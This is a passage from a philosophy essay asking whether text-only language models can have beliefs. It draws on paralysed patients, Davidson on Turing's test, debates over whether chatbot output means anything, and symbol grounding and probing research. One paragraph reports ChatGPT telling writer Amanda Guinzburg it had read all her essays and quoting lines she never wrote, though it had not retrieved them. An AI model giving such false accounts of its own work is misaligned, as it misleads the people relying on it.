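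The researchers also looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers could partly decode the remembered directions from a brain area involved in speech, presumably because the participant was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". They could not do so when the participant had to remember a shape drawn in three lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

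Systems like this normally use a statistical model of language to turn noisy brain signals into likely sentences, so part of the result may come from the software rather than the person. For the counting task, Kunz and colleagues used a model that treated every number as independent of the one before, so that the software couldn't supply the counting. But when they asked participants to think freely, for instance about a favourite food, the output was mostly gibberish.

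They found another difference in brain activity between attempting to say a word and imagining it, including in the participant who could no longer speak at all. So a person can silently think a sentence without suppressing an attempt to say it. This is some evidence against the idea that thinking is just blocked speech. It is not direct evidence about belief, because people can silently think sentences they believe are false.

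### Children who never moved normally

Smith, the accident victims and the man with ALS had all moved around in the world for years or decades before they were paralysed, so they meet the history version of the action requirement. People who never had ordinary movement are a harder case for it.

In 1962, the linguist Eric Lenneberg described a boy who had never been able to speak because he was born without control of his speech muscles. The boy could still answer grammatically complicated questions, and he obeyed orders from a tape recording, which couldn't have given him hints through gestures or facial expressions. Stromswold and Lichtenstein review his case in *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children* and describe another child who had almost no speech but no difficulty understanding it. These children show that people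 can learn to understand a language without being able to speak it. But Lenneberg's boy could move well enough to obey orders, so his case isn't evidence about what happens without action.

Spinal muscular atrophy comes closer. It is a genetic disease that destroys the spinal nerve cells that control muscles but leaves the senses normal. In type 1, symptoms begin in the first six months of life and the child never sits unaided. Babies with type 0, which is more severe, are almost completely paralysed at birth, and according to *Beyond Gross Motor Function* they don't survive beyond six months. So the children who come nearest to never having moved die too young for anyone to test what they think.

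Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 children with type 1, aged 3 to 11, who had not received the new drugs for the disease. The children had taken a test in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern. Since they couldn't point, an examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the child signalled yes or no with an eye movement, an eyebrow or a sound. Their median IQ on this test was 120, and the lowest was 100. Thirteen also finished a grammar test, in which they chose the picture that matched a sentence. Their median score was at the 50th percentile for their age.

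The researchers also scored each child's movement from 0 to 64. The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, scored 3 and 4 and had no functional speech, but both had an IQ of 110. Across the whole group, movement and IQ were almost uncorrelated. That is striking, though the study had no control group and estimated IQ from a single kind of reasoning puzzle. It also included only children who already had a way of saying yes and no, which excluded any child who was unable to communicate.

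Other studies are less encouraging. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine studies. Three found normal cognition, three found better than normal performance in some respects, and three found impairments. Impairments were more common in studies that included type 1. In one of these studies, 12 children with type 1 used their gaze to match pairs on a screen. They did as well as healthy children at matching identical pictures, but worse at harder tasks such as matching numerals to written numbers. Some may have been unfamiliar with the equipment, and matching numerals also depends on what a child has been able to learn at home or at school.

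*Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a girl and a boy with type 1 whose IQ scores were 40 or below. It also cites a study of 20 treated children with type 1, 55 per cent of whom had cognitive deficits. Nobody knows how much of this is due to lack of movement. The boy's brain scan showed abnormalities, and the disease may affect the brain directly. Both children also had little speech and, the researchers suggest, little social contact or schooling. The children took versions of the Wechsler tests, which Zappa and colleagues consider unreliable for children this weak.

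Children with the milder type 2 can sit but not walk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* describes experiments with young children of this type who had never crawled. In one study that Polido and colleagues review, an experimenter hid a toy in one of three cups and turned the tabletop through 180 degrees. The 12 two-year-olds with type 2 found the toy as often as healthy children did. This shows that a child can keep track of a hidden object without ever having moved around on her own. The case is very similar to that of the chimpanzee and its apple, and these children could also reach, as the chimpanzee could.

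Whether moving helps a child's mind develop is a different question from whether belief consists partly in being able to act. If children who can't explore learn less about the world, that is a fact about where beliefs come from. The girl Yang and colleagues describe could respond to her name and understand simple instructions, and her low IQ score is no reason to say that she had no beliefs.

### How much action is left

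The cases of Smith and the man with ALS both refute the claim that belief requires movement at the time. The claim that it requires only a readiness to act is much more plausible, since everyone in these studies seems to have wanted things and used whatever means they had to get them. The man who asked for soup did not need new desires before he could use the speller, and he spelled his first words about three weeks after first hearing the tones. By Strawson's standard, the researchers seem to have helped an existing agent get round an obstacle rather than made a new agent.

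We would expect this result whether or not the readiness version is true. Researchers learn what a paralysed person believes only when that person does something deliberately, even if it is only imagining tennis. A human Weather Watcher, who believed things but had no tendency to do anything, would produce no response in any of these experiments and would look just like the 181 unresponsive patients in whom Bodien and colleagues detected no response to the tasks. So the experiments can't refute the readiness version, and their failure to do so gives it little support.

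The history version is also still open, but only if very little history is enough. The two children with the lowest movement scores could control small signals and little else, yet they reasoned as well as children with more movement. If a belief got its content from the thinker's past actions, we might expect children who had done much less to have poorer beliefs, but this small group showed no sign of that. A defender can say that signalling yes and no to parents for years is plenty of history. That may be right, but then the history doesn't have to include moving about, handling things or going to get an apple. The reasoning version is consistent with all of these cases.

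### The comparison with a text-only model

A chatbot's inability to reach for the apple doesn't rule out its having beliefs, any more than a locked-in person's does. These cases also help the argument that text-only models have beliefs, because they show that someone can express beliefs through a very narrow channel. The young man in Monti's scanner needed only two signals, and the man with ALS communicated a great deal at one character a minute.

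But before he used the speller, his family had good reasons to think he had beliefs. He had talked and acted like anyone else for 30 years, and a brain scan before his operation showed no signs of degeneration. People who use a chatbot have only its text and whatever researchers can find out about how the model produces it, and the model was trained on what people with beliefs have written.

He could also hear, and feel whether his head was at the right height. If he wrote that it was too low and a carer raised it, he could tell whether that had worked. A text-only model can detect that someone has moved the apple only if someone writes that they have. He also wanted his head higher, so it mattered to him whether his belief about its height was true. It is much less clear that a text-only model wants anything in this sense, or that connecting it to something would let it act on a desire it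 already had, as the speller did for him.

The paralysed people in these studies all had senses, wants and a past, so their cases can show that belief doesn't require movement, but not whether it requires those other things. A sceptic about text-only models could reasonably stop objecting that the models don't move and argue instead that they lack senses, wants or a past. That argument would need support from other evidence.

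## The language requirement applied to text-only models

Davidson argued that dogs have no beliefs because they don't speak. A chatbot produces fluent English, so it seems to come closer than a dog to meeting his requirement. But Davidson also held that nothing speaks unless it has beliefs, so people can argue either that a chatbot has beliefs because it speaks, or that it doesn't really speak because it has no beliefs.

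Suppose a chatbot replies, "The food is in the left box," and two people agree that whatever speaks has beliefs. One assumes that the chatbot speaks and concludes that it has beliefs. The other assumes that a program trained to predict text has no beliefs and concludes that the chatbot isn't speaking, however good its sentences look. Both arguments are valid, and they differ only in what they assume about the chatbot.

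Fluency can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept that the chatbot is fluent. The sceptic would also be arguing in a circle if they said that the chatbot has no beliefs because it doesn't really use language, and that it doesn't really use language because it has no beliefs. Each side needs independent evidence about the chatbot. So even if Davidson was right that belief requires language, that wouldn't be enough to show whether chatbots believe anything.

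### Davidson on Turing's test

Davidson asked what such evidence would look like in *Turing's Test* (1990). Forty years earlier, the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer, and tries to work out from the typed answers which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. Davidson thought this was probably right, but he wanted to know what it would prove. He simplified the game by removing the person, so the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it thinks.

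Davidson conceded that the machine's answers are grammatical, fit the questions and seem to show knowledge of the world. He argued that this can't be an accident, so somebody's thought must be responsible for the answers, but it may not be the machine's. Perhaps a programmer who understood English connected the words with things in the world, and then gave the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The answers would then have the meaning the programmer gave them, but the machine would mean nothing by them. So the typed answers show that the machine has mastered syntax, the rules for combining words, but not that it has a semantics, a connection between its words and what they are about.

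We don't usually have this problem with people. Once we know that a speaker is a person, we can assume she learned her words in the ordinary way, by dealing with the things they stand for. If we don't know her language, we can watch how her words depend on events we can see too. This helps explain why people could trust the messages that the man with ALS spelled one letter at a time. They already knew he had learned the word "soup" as other people do. Turing's interrogator knows nothing about the machine's past and can't see what its answers depend on.

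Davidson therefore wanted the interrogator to watch the machine respond to things that both could observe. He held that all thought requires this triangle of two creatures and a shared world. A quick look might still not be enough, because someone could fit a computer with sensors and program it to produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, even though it knows nothing about dogs.

Davidson borrowed an example from Putnam to show why the past matters. In it, a man has never come across a dog but has met many "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When he finally sees a dog, he says "That's a dog", as we would. But he learned the word from cogs, so his word applies to cogs and he has made a mistake. Davidson concluded that thought and meaning require a particular sort of history, though he admitted it was unclear exactly what sort.

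Davidson thought that Turing's test fails because it "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". This is nearly the opposite of the familiar complaint that Turing looked only at behaviour and ignored what goes on inside. Davidson had no objection to judging a machine from outside, and he agreed with Turing that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the thing. He also saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't think, provided that it resembled a person physically in important ways and had an appropriate history. The material didn't matter to him. In a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, he wrote that he wouldn't change his mind about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips.

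Some of what Davidson said about computers is out of date. In the companion essay, he discussed a computer that tells people that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. He argued that the computer doesn't know this, because it knows nothing about flights, Turin or the days of the week, and according to his holism nothing can have one belief on its own. Today's chatbots produce correct sentences about all three. A critic can still doubt that these sentences express beliefs, but can no longer point to such large gaps in what the computer can say.

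The objection about history still applies, because a text-only model has been trained on writing about dogs but has never encountered a dog. Davidson required only that a thought about squid trace back causally "somehow" to squid, and text by people who have seen squid might provide such a route. Whether it does is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of what connects words to things.

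Davidson also overlooked that both sides of a typed conversation can observe text. A user can paste in a paragraph, ask which word occurs most often, then change the paragraph and ask again. If the answers change as they should, she has seen that they depend on text that she and the model both have access to. This would show at most that the model's words are connected to words and sentences, not to things such as dogs, and Davidson could still ask about the model's history. But his claim that the interrogator has "no clue" to the machine's semantics seems too strong.

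### Kuczynski's reply

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that causes help determine what someone is thinking about, but denies that this shows anything about whether they can think. Suppose that John sees Bob, while an exact duplicate of John sees an exact duplicate of Bob. The two men have indistinguishable experiences, but John's thoughts are about Bob because Bob caused them. Now suppose that a sandstorm assembles "Robo-John", which responds to every question as John would. It has never had any connection with Plato, even through books, so when it says "Plato was wise", it isn't referring to him. As Kuczynski reads him, Davidson infers from such failures that Robo-John doesn't think. Kuczynski replies that they show only that it lacks certain thoughts, not that it is unable to think.

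Kuczynski's main example is a brain in a vat that receives the same stimulation as an ordinary brain. It can't think about Socrates or water, but it can dream and do mathematics, and nobody would call a duplicate of Einstein's brain in a vat stupid. He suggests that it could grasp "existential" propositions, which are about there being something of a certain kind rather than about any particular thing. It couldn't think that Toonces the cat is chasing Fido the dog, but it could think that one four-legged creature is chasing another. He argues that even the concept of a leg requires only knowing what legs are for, not contact with legs.

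Kuczynski also has a fallback, which is that if nobody can grasp any proposition without causal ties to the world, then intelligence doesn't consist in handling propositions. He might then still be able to say that the brain is intelligent, but not that it has beliefs, because a belief is an attitude to a proposition. So his reply works for belief only if a thinker can grasp some propositions without causal ties. If a thinker can, a model with no connection to any box might still believe that seven is a prime number, or that something edible is inside some container.

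The vat example is persuasive partly because we imagine a human brain having experiences, which we can't assume a language model has. Kuczynski doesn't claim that Turing's machine thinks, and he agrees with Davidson that behaving in the right way isn't enough for thought. But he leaves out Davidson's requirement that an interpreter must be able to make out a thought. Davidson would therefore ask how anyone could tell what the brain was thinking. That requirement is hard to accept, though, if it means that Einstein's duplicate has no thoughts. Kuczynski's argument seems to show that a lack of causal ties limits what a thinker can think about, and that more argument is needed to show that it rules out thinking.

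### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

Philosophers now have a similar dispute about whether the text that chatbots produce is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present it as three claims that can't all be true:

1. The text that chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. An utterance is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, meaning roughly that it intends to get something across to an audience.
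3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first claim. They argue for the second with an example in which a woman called Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." They think most people would call her statement false, even though the other meaning of "bat" would make it true. In their view, this is because her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. They don't require her to think about her intention, only that her thought about the animal explains why she said the words.

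Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing that could play this part. The model receives each token as a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the equipment. Since its training rewards only predicting tokens, they say, any beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to occur together. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like Sita's sentence, people might read it as English, but it would mean nothing. They think that we likewise pretend that a chatbot's text comes from a competent speaker. When somebody asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because only that makes the reply useful. Readers can learn something true this way, but on this view the word itself meant neither the animal nor the equipment.

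### Meaning without the speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim by looking at human mistakes. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "rats", has said something false and loses the point. If a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. Because people's words can mean something other than what they intended, Stone and Stojnić conclude that intention isn't what gives words their meaning. They think an utterance is meaningful if it consists of words with the right history, selected by the right kind of process, and that chatbots' text usually meets this condition.

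They also point out that critics of chatbots assume the text means something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which of her essays she should send to a literary agent. Its output included a claim to have read every word of them and quotations she hadn't written, but ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays. We can only call that claim false if it has a meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's bat example is less of a problem for this view than it looks. Stone and Stojnić can say, without appealing to intention, that Sita's statement is false because she selected the word for the animal from her mental vocabulary. The two sides are closer here than their conclusions suggest, since both think something inside Sita determines which word she used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's undemanding kind of intention is also similar to a process that leads from a concept to a word.

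They disagree more sharply about what is inside the model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that "bat" starts with the same number each time, but this doesn't show that the model treats every "bat" alike. Stone and Stojnić describe how training makes a model represent a word differently depending on its surroundings. The representation of "racket" shifts one way near "tennis" and "serve", and another near "din" and "banging". They cite research indicating that models distinguish fine-grained senses of words this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the model has only sorted contexts and still has no information about sports equipment or noise, which is a better objection than the one about numbers.

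Stone and Stojnić compare the chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves in chess even though the program isn't intentionally following the rules. They don't claim that the chatbot itself means what its sentences mean. Davidson argued that a computer doesn't literally play chess, because a player must at least understand what winning is, and a being that wants to win must be able to want other things too. Both points could be right, since a program can make real moves without being a player. In the same way, a chatbot might produce real sentences in a conversation without being a speaker.

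"The chatbot has language" can mean that it produces meaningful English or that it means something by what it produces. Anyone who argues that the chatbot has beliefs because it speaks needs the second sense, since only speech in that sense requires beliefs. Stone and Stojnić defend only the claim that the chatbot produces meaningful English.

### Intentions borrowed from designers

Another answer is that meaning does depend on intention, but the intention can be that of the people who built the system. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account and a bank. When the bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. The general purposes of the bank and its programmers are enough for the name to refer. Likewise, a thermostat that displays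 "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a truth without intending anything, because its makers designed it to display the correct temperature. The paper argues that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false because its designers wanted it to produce true and relevant sentences.

The paper rejects the second claim, but less completely than Stone and Stojnić do, since it still requires an intention somewhere. Davidson took a similar view of the machine whose programmer supplied the meaning of its answers. But nobody supplies the meaning of a chatbot's answers in this way. Stone and Stojnić note that when ChatGPT produced the words "those pieces" in its exchange with Guinzburg, no designer had decided that they should refer to her essays. The bank's programmers hadn't thought about Samuel either, but they had built a system that looks up a particular customer's record and puts his name in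 the message. A designer's general wish for true sentences may explain why we should read a chatbot's output as English, but it doesn't obviously explain what a particular phrase refers to.

Even if the designers' intentions are enough to make a chatbot's output true or false, they give us no reason to attribute beliefs to the chatbot. A thermostat's display can be true, but few people would say the thermostat believes it.

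### From conversation to belief

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the third claim. They start from what they regard as simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question and answers correctly when somebody asks it for the capital of France. On their view, anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something also believes it. They also hold that answering a question is an action, and that anything that acts has intentions. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

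They think philosophers shouldn't start from theories of mind or from details of how the models work. We find out that other people have minds without examining their neurons, so we should be able to do the same with chatbots. They also argue that errors and inventions don't show that a chatbot has no mind, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers too. They are right that a bad answer is weak evidence against belief.

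Cappelen and Dever's starting observation, that ChatGPT answers questions, is much more controversial. If "answers" just means that ChatGPT produces suitable text, then anyone can observe this, but the link from answering to action and intention becomes doubtful. Davidson's flight computer also gave correct answers, though on a much narrower topic. If "answers" means that ChatGPT performs a speech act, as Cappelen and Dever intend, then the link follows more easily, but a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed this. They spend several chapters defending the observation, including against the suggestion that we are only speaking loosely. The comparison with other people also helps less than it seems to if Davidson is right that we understand people so easily because we already know a lot about how people learn to speak.

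Cappelen and Dever take no position on whether these links are part of what belief and action are. They say only that we can reasonably infer one from the other unless there is strong evidence against it. This makes their argument easier to accept, but facts about how a model works could then defeat it. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, given what we know about how it works.

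| | Claim given up | What this implies about the chatbot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Chatbots' text is meaningful | It has at most beliefs about patterns of tokens |
| Stone and Stojnić | Meaning requires communicative intentions | Nothing either way |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Meaning requires the producer's own intentions, since the designers' will do | Nothing either way |
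| Cappelen and Dever | Chatbots have no communicative intentions | It has beliefs much like ours |

Only Cappelen and Dever's answer would support the argument that a chatbot speaks and therefore has beliefs, and they base it on an observation their opponents reject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's answer would support the opposite argument, but it depends on the claim that nothing in the model represents bats or boxes, as opposed to the words "bat" and "box". To test that claim, we would have to find out what a model can learn about things from text alone.

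## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

People usually learn the word "apple" around apples, but a text-only model is trained on it only alongside other words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such a model therefore has no information about the things its words stand for. Cognitive scientists were already discussing this difficulty in 1990, when Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read them.

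Stevan Harnad compared the problem of connecting words to the world to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knew no language could look up one string of shapes, find more shapes, and look those up too. They might learn which shapes go together, but never that one of them stands for horses.

Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to perception. A system would need inner copies of the effects objects have on its senses, and representations that keep only the features that distinguish, say, horses from other animals. Once it could recognise and name some basic kinds of thing, it could learn other words from descriptions that combine those names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see. Harnad was writing about programs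 that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would supply the perceptual part. Language models are neural networks, but the text-only ones receive no input except text.

### Entries, moves and exits

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a useful description of what is missing. He compared using a language to playing a game, with steps into the language, within it and out of it. A woman steps into the language when she sees the apple in the left box and thinks, "The apple is in the left box." She takes a step within it when she infers that the apple isn't in the right box. She steps out of it when she thinks, "I'll take it now," and takes it.

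A text-only model can make moves within language, but it has no entries through perception or exits through action. Most of the cases so far lacked only exits. The Weather Watchers see the clouds, and the man with ALS could hear and feel while he was unable to move. These cases suggest that a thinker can do without exits, but they don't show whether it can do without entries.

Text itself is an exception. When a model counts the words in a paragraph a user has pasted in, its report looks like an entry. Some words may also need only moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that the meaning of "and" or "or" may consist entirely in its relations to other expressions. "Apple" seems different, because if someone could complete any sentence about apples but couldn't tell an apple from a shoe, we would think they had missed something about the word.

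### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that text is not enough in 2020. Their thought experiment goes like this:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer A.
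3. The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because A's messages are like the ones it has already intercepted.
4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can only send back something vague that suited earlier messages.
5. A bear attacks A, who has nothing but some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has no idea what she is asking for.

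The story contains two arguments. The first predicts that a system trained only on text will be exposed when something new comes up. This prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, and they change the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The second argument is that even if the castaways never noticed, the octopus's messages would mean nothing to it, because it has only learned which signals follow which.

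Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus can represent, but they object to the assumption that it could not work out anything about the islands. Scientists guess at microscopic things from patterns in what they can observe, and a clever enough octopus might likewise guess what sort of beings and objects would produce these messages. For example, it might guess that the senders live among solid objects that fall when dropped. This seems possible, but the original story leaves open whether the octopus does it, so our intuition that the octopus understands nothing may come from imagining one that doesn't try to make such guesses.

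### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, asks whether a language model has beliefs, and takes no position on whether its words have meaning. A model will probably complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". It will follow "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Readers know that the first answer is about the real world, the second about a novel and the third about a nursery rhyme, but according to Shanahan the model does the same thing in all three cases, producing words that are likely to come next. He argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

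He is right that these are different, but a system could have both kinds of knowledge, and one might depend on the other. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) reply in *Large Language Models* that describing a model as a next-word predictor leaves out what it learns to represent to predict well. "Twinkle twinkle" is also a special case, because anyone can complete the rhyme without knowing anything about stars, whereas a long discussion of East African geography requires some knowledge of the region.

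Shanahan has a better argument, which doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. He thinks that something can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can generally update them in light of evidence from that world. People can do this by looking, consulting a book, asking someone or arguing, but a bare model can't compare its words with anything outside them. He grants that it "encodes" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks that an encyclopedia believes what is printed in it. Shanahan says that his argument differs from Davidson's because he is asking what a system needs for its sentences to express beliefs, not whether a creature without sentences could have any.

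The ability to check one's beliefs is a plausible requirement for a creature that is still learning about the world, but it is less clear that a believer must always have it. Suppose the completely locked-in woman also lost all her senses overnight. In the morning she would presumably still believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan could answer that she can still think the matter through, or that she learned it when she was able to check. The second answer requires only past checking, which raises the question of whether the believer must have done the checking.

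He also distinguishes a model from the larger system that contains it, and considers what could be added to the system:

- **Outside sources.** If the system regularly consulted something like Wikipedia and corrected its predictions accordingly, Shanahan would find talk of belief more compelling. But he thinks it would still be very different from a person looking something up, who shares a world and a way of life with other speakers.
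- **Images.** A picture might serve as the reality against which the system checks its words. Shanahan worries that most systems of the time had only learned which words go with which pictures. Such a system might say "dog" because it detected a kennel. He would be less worried if the system checked its statements against the image and learned from its mistakes.
- **A body.** A system that controls a robot inhabits the same world as we do. Shanahan's example is SayCan, in which a language model suggests steps for a task such as clearing up a spill, and a separate part of the system estimates which steps are possible. He thinks that its use of language is too limited, and too unlike the way people learn language, for us to attribute beliefs to it without caution.

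Shanahan leaves open whether a system built on a language model could have beliefs. Some of these additions have become common since he wrote in December 2022, so his argument now applies to fewer of the systems people use, though it still applies to a text-only model.

### Reference at second hand

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is connected to the world through other people in a similar way. People who saw apples wrote about them, and the model learned from what they wrote, so its internal states can carry information about apples indirectly.

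They note that researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and inner sensory images, links among words, and the shared understanding that people build in conversation. They think only one sense matters for this problem, which is whatever makes a representation refer to something in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

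A causal chain isn't enough for reference, since smoke carries information about fire but doesn't refer to it. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) therefore adds a second condition, taken from theories on which a representation gets its content from its function. For a system's state to refer to something, it must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carries that information. For example, toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and toads with this state caught more flies. Its function is therefore to detect flies, and it misrepresents a pellet when a toad snaps at one.

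In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their most straightforward example of a language model connecting words to the world is fine-tuning, the further training that follows text prediction. Training a model to give more accurate answers preserves the states that help it to be accurate, and accuracy depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether text prediction alone could make this connection.

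One problem is that raters reward what they think is accurate, which may not be what is accurate. Shanahan says that a fine-tuned model still produces likely words, but now ones that the raters would approve of. If so, perhaps the model's states have the job of tracking approval. But the toad's case has the same difficulty, because evolution would have favoured its visual state equally whether we describe the state as tracking flies, food or small, dark, moving things. Philosophers disagree about which description is right. So the objection shows that it is hard to say exactly what a model's states are about, but not that they are about nothing.

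In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad accepts that people learn most words through other words. His group's work on dictionaries found that someone who had grounded about 1,000 words directly could learn all the rest from definitions. But he insists that a speaker must get those first words some other way, and a text-only model has no such starting set. On his view, blind people can learn a lot about the visible world from what others tell them because they already understand many words from touching, hearing and moving.

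Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that linking a word to an inner sensory image only connects one representation to another. They imagine a model trained to predict the next moment in a complete recording of what people see, hear, feel and do, just as a language model predicts the next word. This model would have plenty of sensory links, but it would have learned everything from records of other people's contact with the world.

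This is a good reply to the version of Harnad's proposal that relies on inner images. It is less effective against his 2023 version, which requires the speaker to be able to recognise and manipulate actual apples. That requirement may be too strong. Some of the children with spinal muscular atrophy could handle almost nothing, yet they understood sentences about as well as other children their age. If Harnad is right that some direct contact is needed, recognising things is probably enough, even for someone who can't manipulate them.

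### What a model can learn from sentences

Goldstein and Levinstein review several theories of representation and argue that language models meet the conditions those theories set, such as carrying information, influencing what the system does and mirroring the structure of the thing represented.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The researchers trained a simple program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might detect a pattern that the model never uses, so they also altered the activity to match a different board. The model's predictions changed to fit the new board, which is good evidence that it was using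 a representation of the board.

We would want the same kind of result for the two swapped boxes, to show whether a model uses a state that represents the apple's position. But a list of moves completely determines where the pieces are, while a story about an apple doesn't determine where any real apple is. Other researchers have proposed that Othello-GPT works partly by applying many narrow rules, which would make its representation of the game less unified than the probe suggests.

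Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples that matched the names of reddish colours to the numerical codes that screens use for them. It could then give roughly the right codes for blues. After seeing examples of "north" and "east" in small grids of digits, it could also label positions to the south and west. It had apparently learned from text how colours and directions are related to each other, and needed only a few examples to apply those relations to the codes and grids. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama-2 models.

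Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that all this is still information about words. Researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces answers, and found that many of the same internal features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. This makes that reply harder to defend, because a state shared by the words for a thing in three languages isn't about any one of those words. But the state might still summarise how all of them are used, so the result doesn't prove that it is about the thing.

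Adam Shai and colleagues tested a situation closer to the octopus's. They trained networks on sequences of symbols produced by a process whose hidden states the networks never observed. The networks' internal activity came to represent how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. So a system that learns only to predict symbols can form something like a hypothesis about what is producing them. The hidden processes were far simpler than the physical world.

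Both pairs of philosophers agree that matching structure isn't enough for reference. Many different things can share a structure, and it is easy to find some mapping between any two sets of objects. A map on which every distance is right could be a map of an island or of an exact copy of that island elsewhere. Presumably its history makes it a map of one island rather than the other, so the argument about second-hand reference matters even if the evidence about colours and cities is very good.

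Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models could do well on standard tests of whether they represent a city's layout or a game, even though their representations were incoherent. Other models that had learned that A is B often failed to answer that B is A. These failures are reasons to doubt that a model's representations are as well organised as a person's, though people also have badly organised ideas about places they know only from reading.

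### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without any senses. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses doesn't show that it can't think.

Mathematics is the easiest case, because a being does not seem to need eyes or ears to think that there is no largest prime number. About a thousand years ago, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in empty space with no sensations, and thought the man would still know that he existed. Thoughts about apples are a harder case, because nothing in the man's situation connects him to apples. At most he could think that there might be things of some kind with certain properties, as Kuczynski said of the brain in a vat.

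In this respect, a text-only model is better off than Avicenna's floating man, since it is trained on an enormous amount of text by people who have eaten apples. But Avicenna and Chalmers ask us to imagine a thinker and then remove its senses, whereas the question here is whether a language model is a thinker at all. Chalmers's argument removes one reason to deny that it is, without giving a reason to believe it.

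### What blind people know and what models miss

If words can replace perception, people who have never seen should know much of what sighted people know about how things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested this in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. They compared 20 people blind from birth with sighted people on tasks such as ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour.

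Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They might infer, for example, that a bat has fur because it is a mammal.

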